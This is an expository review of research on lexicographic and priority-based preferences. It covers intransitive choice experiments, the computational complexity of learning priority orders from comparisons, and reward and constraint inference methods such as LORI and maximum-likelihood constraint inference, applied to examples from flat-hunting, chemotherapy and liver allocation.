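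Tversky screened 18 students and kept the eight who leaned this way. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times from every pair of gambles. One student took a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but took a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who takes a over b and b over c at least half the time also takes a over c at least half the time. Every violation was in the predicted direction, and Tversky judged five students' violations statistically significant. Of 36 other students, 13 chose in the circular way with these gambles, but only 6 did when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning, as we would expect if larger steps more often exceed a threshold.

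In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky kept 15 of the 36 students and built applicants around each student's estimated threshold. About 31% of the triples were circular. The expected share was 20% under the best-fitting transitive account and 30% under the semiorder. None of the students realised that their preferences were circular.

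Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that such data can come from people who never have circular preferences. Suppose Nora ranks three flats x, y, z on a third of days, y, z, x on another third and z, x, y on the rest. She then takes x over y, y over z and z over x two thirds of the time each, although she has a consistent ranking every day. What such a person cannot do is break the triangle inequality:

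P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

This holds because x beats z on any day when x beats y and y beats z. With five or fewer options, these inequalities are the only restrictions on the choices of a person who switches between rankings.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to Tversky's gambles. Six of the eight students violated the limits, but only one violation was statistically significant. They also reanalysed 107 data sets pooled across people and found significant violations in four, no more than chance would produce. In their own experiment, 18 unscreened students chose 20 times from each pair in three sets of gambles, one of them an updated version of Tversky's. One student violated the limits significantly, in two of the three sets. *Risky decision making* (2016) lists this experiment among several that failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern.

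The test can detect consistently circular preferences. If Nora had such preferences and erred 10% of the time, the left-hand side would be 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7. She would pass the test only if she erred at least a third of the time. So Regenwetter and colleagues make a good case that reliably circular preferences are rare, at least in choices between gambles.

Their account may still leave room for priorities. Consider the student who took a over b 75% of the time and a over e 15%. Switching between a ranking by prize and a ranking by chance would not produce this, because a would then beat e as often as it beats b. A mix of rankings comes close only if most of them are like c, d, e, a, b, which starts partway through the order by prize and then returns to its beginning. Someone who screened the gambles by chance of winning would rank them this way, putting those with an acceptable chance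 first and going by prize within each group. If their minimum acceptable chance varied between occasions with suitable frequencies, they would take a over b 73% of the time and a over e 17%, without ever having circular preferences.

Ranyard, Montgomery and Konstantinidis, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (2020), defend Tversky's finding. They reviewed six replications of his gambling task and fitted a simplified version of his additive difference model to each person's choices. The model fitted most people's choices very well, and many of these people violated weak stochastic transitivity in the predicted way. But Regenwetter and colleagues object that people who switch between rankings can violate it too. And since the model can represent weighing as well as thresholds, a good fit would not show that people had strict priorities.

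### Tests that do not depend on circles

In *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, Birnbaum (2010) used three tests besides the test for circles. All were for pairs of gambles with attributes fixed beforehand: the lowest prize, the highest prize and the chance of winning the highest prize.

| Test | What the experimenter does | Weighted sum | Lexicographic semiorder |
|---|---|---|---|
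| Priority dominance | finds a difference on the top attribute that decides the choice, then improves the losing option on the others | choice can reverse | choice stays the same |
| Integration | combines two changes that are each too small to reverse the choice | choice can reverse | choice stays the same |
| Interaction | changes an attribute on which the two options are equal | choice stays the same | choice stays the same |
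| Transitivity | offers every pair from a set of three or more options | no circles | circles possible |

Nora's flats A (100) and B (011) can test for integration. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, she would take a quiet flat over one that was only near and over one that was only cheap, but not over one that was both. Under strict priority, she would take the quiet flat in all three cases.

Interaction is easier to see with gambles. Suppose one gamble pays $60 or $20 and another pays $100 or $10, with the same chance of the higher prize in both. If that chance is 10%, the average winnings are $24 and $19, which favours the first gamble. If it is 90%, they are $56 and $91, which favours the second. Someone following a semiorder ignores the chance because it is the same in both gambles, so their choice should not change between the two cases.

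Birnbaum found systematic violations of priority dominance. Most people combined small changes, as mentioned earlier, and also showed interactions between chances and prizes. Very few made the circular choices that the priority heuristic predicts. Few individuals' choices were compatible with any lexicographic semiorder, whatever the order of attributes or the thresholds. The most common patterns were those Birnbaum had predicted from a model in which people average the prizes, with weights that depend on each prize's chance and rank.

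The violations of priority dominance are the most direct evidence against strict priority, because they show people giving up an advantage that had previously decided their choice. The interactions are equally evidence against a plain weighted sum. These interactions may also be specific to gambles, because a prize is worth little without a chance of winning it, whereas quiet is worth having whatever the rent. Someone could therefore weigh prizes against chances and still refuse to trade quiet for money.

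None of these experiments tests shortlisting in general, because they all use only pairs. To test Expansion and Weak WARP, the same person must also choose from larger menus. With four options and 20 repetitions of each menu, that would take 220 choices, far fewer than the 818 each student made in Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment. The experimenter would still have to decide how much inconsistency to attribute to error or changing tastes.

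## How is a priority order learned from comparisons, and how hard is it?

Suppose an analyst knows which attributes matter to Nora, assumes that she ranks them in a strict priority order, and wants to infer that order from her choices between pairs of flats. This is easy if some order fits all her choices. If none does, finding the order that contradicts the fewest choices can be very hard. A later section drops the assumption that the attributes are known.

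### When some order fits every answer

Wilson, George and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Computation and Complexity of Preference Inference Based on Hierarchical Models*, build the order from the top:

1. Find an attribute that contradicts none of the remaining answers, and put it next in the order. An attribute contradicts an answer if the rejected flat is better on it.
2. Delete the answers that this attribute decides, which are those where the two flats differ on it.
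3. Repeat until no attribute qualifies.

If this deletes every answer, the order fits them all; otherwise, no order does. Here is how the attributes bear on three of Nora's answers.

| Nora's answer | Quiet | Near | Cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 over 011 | agrees | contradicts | contradicts |
| 010 over 001 | tie | agrees | contradicts |
| 101 over 100 | tie | tie | agrees |

Quiet is the only attribute that contradicts none of Nora's answers, so the analyst puts it first and deletes the first answer. Near then contradicts none of the remaining answers, so the analyst puts it second and deletes the second answer. Cheap comes last. The third answer doesn't help determine the order, because 101 is at least as good as 100 on every attribute, but it does show that price matters to Nora, which the method doesn't assume.

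The analyst never has to undo a placement. Suppose some order fits all the answers, and take the first attribute in that order that the analyst has not yet placed. In every remaining answer, the options tie on all the attributes before it. If they differ on this attribute, Nora must therefore have chosen the option that is better on it, so the analyst can always place it next. With careful programming, the number of steps is proportional to the number of attributes times the number of answers.

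Ranking attributes by validity, as take-the-best does, can fail on the same kind of data. Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, give an example that also works for flats. Nora chooses 010 over 001, 100 over 010, 101 over 010 and 111 over 100, all consistent with her order. Quiet predicts her choice in both pairs where the flats differ on it, cheap in two out of three, and near in two out of four. Ranking by validity therefore puts cheap ahead of near and mispredicts her first choice. But the two pairs that near mispredicts are already decided by quiet. The step-by-step method removes those pairs, after which near predicts both remaining choices, so the method recovers Nora's order.

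### One contradictory answer

Suppose Nora gives the three answers in the table and then chooses 011 over 110. Quiet contradicts the new answer, near contradicts the first, and cheap contradicts the first two. No attribute qualifies, so the method stops before placing any.

The analyst might look instead for the order with the fewest errors. Two of the six possible orders make one error each, and the other four make two each. Quiet-near-cheap gets the new answer wrong, and near-cheap-quiet gets the first answer wrong. After a single new answer, it is equally plausible that quiet comes first or last. The two orders disagree on six of the nine pairs in which each flat has some advantage, so it matters a good deal which one the software happens to report. Asking whether Nora prefers 100 or 010 would break the tie.

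Schmitt and Martignon's greedy method tolerates errors: at each stage, it places the attribute that contradicts the fewest remaining answers. Here, "quiet" and "near" each contradict one answer and "cheap" contradicts two, so the method can start with either "quiet" or "near". Starting with "quiet" produces the order quiet, near, cheap, while starting with "near" produces near, cheap, quiet.

### Why minimising errors is hard

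An analyst can try all six orders of three attributes, but 20 attributes have about 2.4 billion billion orders. Yee and colleagues describe a dynamic programme that solves small problems exactly. Such a programme can save work because the number of errors an attribute adds depends on which attributes come before it, but not on their order. The computer therefore needs to store only the lowest number of errors for each set of attributes that might come first. Twenty attributes have about a million such sets, which is manageable, but each further attribute doubles the number.

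Schmitt and Martignon prove that deciding whether some order makes at most k errors is NP-complete. Counting a given order's errors is easy. But a fast method for finding an order with at most k errors, whenever one exists, could also be used to solve a large family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. A method is fast here if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, an assumption written as P ≠ NP.

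The proof translates another hard problem, called vertex cover, into a set of answers. Imagine a museum that wants to post guards at junctions so that every corridor has a guard at one end or both, using as few guards as possible. Give each junction its own attribute and add one extra attribute, say a balcony. Let R be a flat with every junction's attribute but no balcony. The chooser gives two kinds of answer:

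- For each junction, the chooser prefers a flat that has a balcony but lacks that junction's attribute to R. An order gets this right only if the balcony comes before the attribute.
- For each corridor, the chooser prefers R to a flat that has a balcony but lacks the attributes of both junctions at its ends. An order gets this right only if at least one of the two attributes comes before the balcony.

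Moving an attribute ahead of the balcony corresponds to posting a guard at its junction. It causes one error and prevents an error for every corridor that meets there. Leaving a corridor unguarded also causes one error, so posting a guard at one of its ends instead never increases the total. The lowest possible number of errors therefore equals the lowest number of guards needed to watch every corridor.

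Suppose three junctions stand for the attributes quiet, near and cheap, and a corridor joins each pair. The chooser would give up any one of these attributes for a balcony, but not any two. That makes six answers, three about single attributes and three about pairs, and every priority order gets at least two of them wrong. A weighted sum gets all six right if each junction's attribute has weight 1 and the balcony has weight 1.5. The same weights work for any museum, so the hard cases in this proof are people who weigh attributes and never make a mistake.

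Someone who follows a priority order but occasionally slips may be much easier to analyse. Suppose Nora answers all 28 pairs of flats many times and errs 10% of the time. Quiet would contradict about 6% of her answers, near 17% and cheap 23%, so the greedy method would almost certainly choose quiet first. Among the remaining answers, near would contradict about 7% and cheap 20%, so near would come next. The hardness result is no reason for an analyst not to try, though this example doesn't prove that such people are always easy to analyse.

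Finding a nearly best order is also hard. Schmitt and Martignon adapt the construction to corridors that join any number of junctions, a problem known as hitting set. They conclude that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee that the number of errors stays within a constant multiple of the minimum, however large the constant. Their greedy method guarantees a multiple no larger than the number of attributes. In one of their examples, with six attributes and six answers, it gets every answer wrong, while an order that starts with the sixth attribute gets only two wrong. The greedy method puts the sixth attribute last because that attribute contradicts two answers, and does not count the four that the attribute gets right.

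A priority order is easiest to learn from a survey in which every flat lacks at most one attribute. Each informative answer then shows directly that one attribute comes before another, and if the answers contain no cycles, a computer can sort the attributes in time proportional to the size of the data. But a weighted sum with its weights in the same order fits these answers equally well, so they provide no evidence that the person uses strict priorities rather than weights.

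### Counting correct predictions instead

Kohli, Boughanmi and Kohli (2019), in *Randomized Algorithms for Lexicographic Inference*, study shoppers who choose products such as electronic tablets. Each tablet has one level of each attribute, for example one brand and one price, and the priority order ranks levels instead of whole attributes. A shopper might look first for an iPad, then for a low price, then for a Galaxy. They try to find the order that correctly predicts the most choices.

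This problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. When each product has its own level, ordering the levels amounts to ranking the products. The task is then to find the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes, an NP-hard problem that John Kemeny posed in 1959 for combining voters' rankings of candidates.

Kohli and colleagues propose a randomized method:

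1. Give each level j a value vⱼ, and choose the values that make the recorded answers most probable under the formula below.
2. Add random noise to each value, sort the levels from highest to lowest, and count how many answers this order predicts correctly.
3. Repeat step 2 many times and keep the best order.

The probability that one run predicts the answer "i over h" correctly is

P(i over h) = (sum of exp(vⱼ) over levels that only i has) / (sum of exp(vⱼ) over levels that only one of the two has).

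This is the elimination-by-aspects model with aspect weights exp(vⱼ). If all the values are equal, the probability is one half, because each option has the same number of levels that the other lacks. For example, if flat A is quiet, far and expensive and flat B is noisy, near and cheap, a random order is equally likely to start with one of A's levels or one of B's. The fitted values make the recorded answers at least as probable as equal values do, so the geometric mean of their probabilities is at least one half. The ordinary average is at least as large as the geometric mean, so a run predicts at least half of the answers correctly on average.

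Step 1 does not seem to be a convex problem in general, although Kohli and colleagues also describe it as one. In a convex problem, a program that keeps improving the fit cannot get stuck at a poor solution. Suppose two tablets each have two levels that the other lacks, and all four values are equal. Raising one of the preferred tablet's values and lowering the other by the same amount improves the fit, and so does the opposite change, which cannot happen in a convex problem. The guarantee still holds, because it needs only values that fit at least as well as equal ones.

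A guarantee of half is weak, because if the best order predicts 95 answers out of 100 correctly, the method could predict 50 on average and make ten times as many errors. The guarantee is therefore compatible with Schmitt and Martignon's result, which concerns the number of errors. They leave open how well a fast method can approximate the largest number of correct predictions. They also show that an analyst who is free to choose which value of each attribute is better can get at least half the answers right without reordering the attributes.

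### Priority orders for tablet buyers

In practice, the randomized method did much better than its guarantee. Kohli and colleagues applied it to the choices of 137 people interested in buying a tablet. Each person made 15 choices among three tablets that differed in brand, screen size, hard drive, memory, battery life and price. No tablet was better than another on every attribute, so the data had no easy pairs that every sensible rule would predict. Each choice provided two comparisons, between the chosen tablet and each of the others. The researchers repeatedly held out two of each person's 30 comparisons and predicted them from the rest.

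| Method, fitted to each person | Correct on fitted answers | Correct on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with weights that vary between people | 84% | 76% |
| Greedy | 87% | 78% |
| Local search, which swaps levels while this helps | 92% | 77% |
| Levels sorted by fitted value, without noise | 92% | 81% |
| Randomized, best of 1,000 runs | 95% | 82% |

The randomized method's orders fitted every answer for 39% of people and all but one for another 23%. Such close fits are easier to get when, as here, each order ranks about 20 levels and is fitted to only 30 comparisons. The held-out answers are a better test, and the priority orders predicted them more accurately than the logit model, by about 5 percentage points.

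This advantage probably arises because a priority order is a better guess than a set of weights when there are few answers to learn from. Kohli and colleagues report that logit models fitted to each person separately matched almost all the answers used to fit them, but predicted only 76% of the held-out ones. The advantage is not evidence that the buyers refused to make trade-offs, because a weighted sum could reproduce any of these priority orders, as with Nora's flats.

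People's priority orders also differed. Price came first for 46% of the sample, brand for 31% and some other feature for 23%. A single order for everyone predicted at most 68% of the answers, and no single rule could have predicted more than 73%, because people gave different answers to the same pairs. The randomized method was fast enough to be practical, taking about 70 seconds for all 137 people, compared with almost 19 minutes for the logit model.

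Besides the dynamic programme, Yee and colleagues proposed a greedy method for larger problems, as did Jedidi and Kohli. Priority rules were also common in these earlier data. According to Kohli and colleagues, about two thirds of the people in Yee and colleagues' study used them to rank smartphones. The share was about the same in Jedidi and Kohli's study of personal computers, which also counted several variants of the rule.

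### How many answers are enough?

The number of answers an analyst needs depends on how flexible the rule is. Computer scientists measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of questions that can be chosen so that every possible combination of answers fits some version of the rule. Suppose an analyst asks Nora whether she would rather give up quiet or nearness, and then whether she would rather give up quiet or a low rent. Each of the four possible pairs of answers fits some priority order, so her answers cannot count against her having one.

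Schmitt and Martignon prove that the VC dimension of strict priority orders over n yes/no attributes is exactly n if the analyst must also learn which value of each attribute is better, and at least n − 1 if the analyst already knows. The number of answers needed for reliable prediction is proportional to this dimension, so 20 attributes need about twice as many as 10. A weighted sum of n attributes also has a VC dimension of n. So in the worst case, assuming strict priority hardly reduces the number of answers needed, even though there are far fewer orders than sets of weights.

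### Orders that depend on earlier attributes

Nora's second priority might depend on the first. Suppose she looks next at distance among quiet flats, but at rent among noisy ones, because she would put up with noise mainly to save money. She then prefers a quiet, near flat (110) to a quiet, cheap one (101), but a noisy, cheap flat (001) to a noisy, near one (010). No fixed order produces both preferences. A plain weighted sum can't either, because near would need a larger weight than cheap for the first preference and a smaller one for the second.

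A lexicographic preference tree can represent such preferences. Each branching point has an attribute and a ranking of its values, and the branches lead to whatever the person considers next. To compare two flats, the analyst follows the branches to the first attribute on which the flats differ. Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022), in *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences*, also let a branching point hold several attributes, whose combinations the person ranks directly. In their example, a traveller would rather leave now than next month. They consider the means of transport and the city together if they leave now, but look first at the transport and then at the city if they have to wait.

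Fargier and colleagues learn from sales records, which show what people bought but not what they rejected. They look for the tree that ranks the items sold as high as possible on average. The best single fixed order is quick to compute. With yes/no attributes, it sorts the attributes from most to least one-sided. If 90% of the flats let are quiet, 70% are near and 60% are cheap, the order is quiet, near, cheap. But the same figures could arise because 90% of the flats on the market were quiet. The method assumes that people are more likely to buy what they rank higher, which may fail if the best-liked items are scarce.

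The number of sales needed to learn an order grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. By Fargier and colleagues' formula, about 12,800 sales are enough to learn a fixed order over 30 yes/no attributes, and about 16,900 are enough for 300. With that many sales, there is a 95% probability that the average rank of the chosen items in the learned order differs from their average rank in the true order by at most 10% of the number of possible items. Attributes far down the order add little to the number of sales needed because they hardly affect an item's rank. These figures are upper limits, and fewer sales would probably be enough. For trees, the limit grows with the square of the number of branches, so it is 16 times as high for four branches as for one.

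Fargier and colleagues suspect that finding the best tree is NP-hard in general. A single branching point that holds all the attributes can represent any ranking, so the claim that someone follows a tree is meaningless unless the tree's size is limited.

### Asserting only what every order implies

Often several orders fit the answers equally well. If the analyst knows only that Nora chooses 010 over 001, near must come before cheap, which leaves three possible orders: quiet-near-cheap, near-quiet-cheap and near-cheap-quiet. The analyst could predict her choices on new pairs by majority vote among these orders. Two of the three rank 100 above 001, and two rank 010 above 100. This method treats the three orders as equally likely, which may be wrong if most people put quiet first.

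Wilson and colleagues are more cautious and predict a choice only if every order that fits the answers agrees on it. To check this without listing the orders, they add the opposite of the prediction to the answers and run the step-by-step method. If no order fits the enlarged set, the prediction follows.

Suppose Nora has taken 100 over 010 and 100 over 001, and the analyst wants to know whether she would take flat A (100) over flat B (011). The analyst assumes that B is at least as good as A and checks whether any priority order fits this assumption and her two answers. Ranking quiet first contradicts the assumption, ranking near first contradicts her first answer, and ranking cheap first contradicts her second. No attribute can go first, so the assumption is false and Nora must prefer A. But this prediction is cautious only if she has a priority order. If she instead adds up weights of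 4 for quiet, 3 for near and 2 for cheap, she would give the same two answers but prefer B.

*Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages* (Wilson and George, 2024) extends the method to people whose preferred value of each attribute is unknown, and to statements about only some of the attributes. In its example, a traveller prefers a daytime economy flight with KLM to a night business-class flight with KLM, and finds the night flight at least as good as a daytime economy flight with LAN. The only orders that fit put the airline first and KLM above LAN, so these two answers are enough to predict that the traveller will take any KLM flight over any LAN flight. If the traveller instead weighs the attributes against each other, some of those predictions may be badly wrong.

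An analyst might allow a little weighing by letting attributes share a level of importance, for example by adding up the scores for noise and rent before comparing distance. The method is as fast as before if the analyst decides beforehand which attributes belong together. But if the groups have to be learned, checking whether a prediction follows becomes coNP-complete, which in the worst case is about as hard as finding the order with the fewest errors. Wilson and colleagues prove that this holds even when each level can contain at most two attributes.

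## Can ranked objectives be learned when nobody supplies the attributes?

The methods in the last section need a list of attributes before they can learn an order, but sometimes nobody has one. A doctor may know which of two courses of treatment went better, while the record holds only a series of measurements, so the analyst has to work out what the doctor was comparing. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) propose lexicographically-ordered reward inference (LORI) for such cases in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*. From choices between pairs of options, LORI learns several reward functions, each of which scores every option. It also learns which reward comes first.

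### Passing a comparison down the levels

LORI has one reward function rᵢ for each level of priority i. When a person compares options x and y at that level, x can turn out significantly better, significantly worse or not significantly different. The three probabilities are:

Better: Bᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ)))

Worse: Wᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(x) − εᵢ)))

Not significantly different: Eᵢ = 1 − Bᵢ − Wᵢ

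The threshold εᵢ is the lead at which x has an even chance of counting as better. The noise parameter αᵢ determines how sharp the threshold is. When αᵢ is large, leads above the threshold nearly always decide the choice and leads below it rarely do. When αᵢ is zero, the person is equally likely to choose either option.

A lower level matters only if no level above it shows a significant difference, so

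P(x over y) = B₁ + E₁B₂ + E₁E₂B₃ + …

Suppose Nora compares noise first, with a threshold of 3 decibels, and then travel time, with a threshold of 5 minutes. Both noise parameters are 1. One flat is 2 decibels quieter, and the other is 10 minutes closer to her work.

- On noise, the quieter flat counts as better with probability 1/(1 + e¹) = 26.9% and as worse with probability 1/(1 + e⁵) = 0.7%. That leaves 72.4% for no significant difference.
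- On travel time, the nearer flat counts as better with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁵) = 99.3%.
- Nora therefore takes the quieter flat about 27% of the time and the nearer one 0.7% + 72.4% × 99.3%, or about 73%. In the remaining 0.5% of cases neither level decides.

If the quieter flat were 6 decibels quieter, it would win on noise alone 95% of the time. LORI is a noisy version of the lexicographic semiorder. It approaches plain strict priority, where any difference counts, as the threshold shrinks to zero and the noise parameter grows even faster. Setting the threshold to exactly zero would instead make Eᵢ zero, so the first level would decide every choice and the model would be an ordinary logit.

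### Finding the order and the number of levels

The analyst chooses a general form for the rewards, such as a weighted sum of the measurements. A program adjusts the weights and thresholds at all levels together to make the recorded choices more probable. The analyst doesn't have to specify the order of the objectives, because every level starts with the same form. Noise can end up at the first level and travel time at the second, or the reverse, depending on which fits the choices better.

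However, the program may not find the best fit. In the example, the probability that Nora takes the quieter flat can't fall below 27%, no matter how badly that flat does at the second level. If the program starts with second-level rewards that are badly wrong, small changes to them make almost no difference to the fit, so there is little indication of how to correct them.

The analyst also chooses the number of levels. Hüyük and colleagues argue that a few are usually enough, because the tenth reward matters only when the first nine all leave the choice undecided. They simulated a person with ten levels and fitted LORI to 10,000 choices. The error in the predicted probabilities fell sharply from one level to three, then more slowly up to seven. Adding further levels did not help, so an analyst who stopped at seven would count seven priorities instead of ten.

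### Circular choices

With two levels, LORI can reproduce the kind of cycle that a semiorder produces. Hüyük and colleagues give an example with three options whose first and second rewards are (−0.6, 2), (0, 0) and (0.6, −2), with all thresholds and noise parameters equal to 1. They state that the person chooses the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first, each with probability above one half. But their formula gives 48%, 48% and 55%, because some comparisons remain undecided at both levels. If the person settles these by tossing a coin, the probabilities rise to 53%, 53% and 56%.

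As with the semiorder's circle, no single reward can do this, even with a threshold. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes such a threshold model, which Luce proposed in 1956, and notes that its strict preferences are still transitive.

But a person who switches between consistent rankings could also produce these figures. The triangle inequality from the section on patterns of choice requires 0.53 + 0.53 − 0.44 to be at most 1, and it equals 0.62. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, favour this explanation for circular choices by AI language models. They asked seven models to compare jokes, cities, isotopes and people in moral dilemmas. In nearly all cases, a single ranking with independent noise could not account for the circular choices, and a mixture of rankings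 often predicted new answers better. They mention comparison on several dimensions as another possible cause but do not fit a model of it, so we can't tell from their results whether ranked rewards would have done as well.

### Simulated cancer doctors

Hüyük and colleagues tested LORI on simulated chemotherapy, which shrinks tumours but lowers the white blood cell count. Their simulated experts' first objective was an average white-cell count of at least 5, and their second was the smallest possible tumour. Counts above 5 scored no higher than 5, so tumour size could affect the choice among treatments that met the first objective.

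The experiment used 1,000 generated treatment histories in which clinicians followed the best policy half the time and otherwise decided at random whether to treat. The experts compared 1,000 pairs of histories according to LORI's own formula, so their preferences were lexicographic by construction, with some noise. Even when two histories had equal white-cell scores, the experts treated them as significantly different 20% of the time.

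The researchers fitted a two-level LORI model and T-REX, which learns a single reward, to the same comparisons. They tested both on 1,000 new pairs and used the learned rewards to train treatment policies. In an appendix, they repeated the study with experts who used a weighted sum of the two objectives, with 0.8 on the white-cell count and 0.2 on a small tumour. The table gives averages over five repeats.

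| | Experts rank the objectives | Experts weigh the objectives |
|---|---|---|
| LORI, correct on new pairs | 92.4% ± 2.7 | 96.9% ± 0.3 |
| One reward, correct on new pairs | 89.1% ± 0.6 | 97.0% ± 0.2 |
| LORI's policy preferred to the clinicians' | 71.5% ± 3.8 | 79.0% ± 1.3 |
| One reward's policy preferred to the clinicians' | 65.7% ± 1.2 | 72.8% ± 1.4 |
| Policy trained on the true objectives preferred to the clinicians' | 75.1% ± 1.3 | 74.4% ± 1.7 |

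LORI predicted better than the single reward when the experts ranked their objectives, and about equally well when they weighed them. This is encouraging because the second level improved prediction only when the experts had one. But LORI's lead of 3.3 points is only slightly larger than its error bar. That error bar is over four times as wide as the single reward's, perhaps because the program got stuck at a poor fit in some repeats.

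LORI had a second advantage in the comparison. Its rewards could level off above a learned cap, much like the experts' indifference to white-cell counts above 5, while the single reward was a plain weighted sum. A single reward with a cap on the white-cell count might have narrowed the gap.

With LORI, too, the researchers supplied the two measurements that mattered, so it only had to learn how to combine them, where to put the cap and which combination came first. It might do much worse with fifty laboratory values, most of them irrelevant.

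The results for the policies are harder to interpret. When the experts ranked the objectives, they preferred LORI's policy to the single reward's 69% of the time, but with an error bar of 15 points. Policies also depend on the training algorithm, not only on the rewards. Hüyük and colleagues used an algorithm from 1998. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) describe the earlier algorithms for ranked objectives as heuristics without theoretical guarantees. When the experts weighed the objectives, they preferred LORI's policy to the supposedly optimal one 54% of the time, which is possible because the policy with the highest average reward need not win the most pairwise comparisons.

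### Who gets the liver?

The second study used real decisions. Hüyük and colleagues took 3,942 livers that became available in the United States and compared each recipient with the other patients waiting at the time. This gave 2,450,718 comparisons, or about 620 for each liver. They described each patient by need and benefit. Need is higher when the patient would probably survive fewer days without a transplant, and benefit is the number of extra days the transplant would probably give.

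The single reward was 0.0086 × benefit + 0.0137 × need. At this rate, 1.6 extra days of benefit make up for one day of need, however large the difference in need. LORI learned these two rewards:

r₁ = 0.0001 × benefit + 0.0139 × need, with a threshold of 0.8944

r₂ = 0.0562 × benefit + 0.0002 × need, with a threshold of 1.8830

The first level consists almost entirely of need and the second almost entirely of benefit. Dividing the first threshold by the weight on need gives 64 days. Hüyük and colleagues conclude that no difference in benefit can outweigh a difference in need of more than about 65 days.

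"Outweigh" here means making the less needy patient the more likely recipient. Suppose one patient's need is greater by 100 days, but the other would gain 1,000 more days from the transplant. Under the single-reward model, the needier patient has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the liver. Under LORI, that chance is about 60%, which is still far from strict priority. The two predictions differ so much for pairs like this that real allocations should show which model is closer to the truth, but Hüyük and colleagues do not report how accurately either model predicted the allocations.

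The result also does not show that any doctor puts need strictly first. As Hüyük and colleagues explain, the American system offered livers to patients according to their MELD score, which measures how sick they are. Clinicians could then refuse an offer and wait for a liver that would benefit their patient more. Need could therefore come first in the data because the system ordered offers by need before clinicians made their decisions, even if every clinician was willing to trade need against benefit.

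The 65-day threshold may not correspond to anything in the rules either. Suppose the system always offered the liver to the patient with the higher MELD score, however small the lead. Estimated survival is a different measure of sickness, so small differences in it would often mispredict who was offered the liver, but large differences would usually predict it correctly. An analyst using estimated survival would therefore find a threshold even though the system had none. The study is reasonable evidence that need carried more weight in the allocation process than a constant exchange rate allows, but it provides little evidence about what the people involved would refuse to trade.

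### Inferring a rule that nobody breaks

Earlier work addresses a simpler case, in which the top level is a constraint that the person never breaks and the analyst already knows the second-level reward. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer such constraints from demonstrations (records of what someone did) instead of comparisons.

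They assume that, without constraints, a person takes each possible route with a probability proportional to exp(R), where R is the route's total reward. A constraint removes some routes and makes the others proportionally more likely. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any route the person took.

Suppose that, if only time mattered, Nora would walk home through the park 60% of the time, along the main road 30% and by the canal 10%. She takes the canal five times in a row, which has a probability of one in 100,000. If the park is off limits, she would take the canal 25% of the time, and the probability of five in a row rises to about one in 1,000. If the main road is off limits too, she would take the canal every time.

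The example also shows the danger of overfitting, because banning everything she hasn't done always fits best. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time, choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability. They stop when another constraint would bring the predicted routes only slightly closer to the observed ones. Finding the best combination of constraints is NP-hard, but this method always removes at least 63% of the probability that the best combination of the same size would remove.

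In a simulated grid world, the method found most of the constraints from 100 demonstrations. It missed a ban on a diagonal move that led away from the goal, since hardly anyone would have made that move anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lenient stopping rule, it fitted the data closely but inferred many constraints that didn't exist. The researchers also learned a reward from walks across an empty floor, then recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle. The method detected the obstacle but also wrongly marked three clear squares as blocked.

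The method cannot learn a constraint that any demonstration violates. If Nora hurries through the park once, the method can no longer infer that she avoids it, whereas LORI would treat the walk as noise. The method also assumes that what it finds is a ban. Nora could have taken the same five walks if she disliked the park enough to make a ten-minute detour but not an hour-long one. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, which is why such methods generally assume that the reward is known.

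Even a constraint that fits well may not be the rule the person follows. A driver whose only rule is never to hit a wall will also never approach one too fast to brake in time. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint inference recovers the set of all situations from which failure is unavoidable, which is larger than the set of failures. The learned constraint therefore depends on the car's brakes as well as the driver's rule, and it could be wrong for the same driver in another car.

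### Several rewards without a ranking

Two more recent methods also learn several rewards, but they combine them using weights instead of ranking them, so both are compensatory. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses weights that add up to one. *LEMUR* (2026) learns a separate reward from each person who gives comparisons, then takes a weighted sum.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people answer that two options are incomparable. In their model, this answer suggests that each option is better on some objective, while a clear preference suggests that one option is better on all of them. They assume that the analyst knows the number of objectives, and note that finding the smallest number that fits the answers is NP-hard. The extra answer helps with people who feel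 torn, but Nora takes a quiet flat over one that is near and cheap without hesitating, so the method would tend to infer that the quiet flat is better on every objective.

An analyst who only wants to predict choices does not need explicit objectives. In *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, Cao, Nock and Davis (2026) simulated people who followed five different rules, including the lexicographic semiorder, and supplied the attributes. More flexible models, such as neural networks, generally predicted better than a logit model for all five rules. However, a neural network that predicts a semiorder well does not give the analyst a list of priorities.

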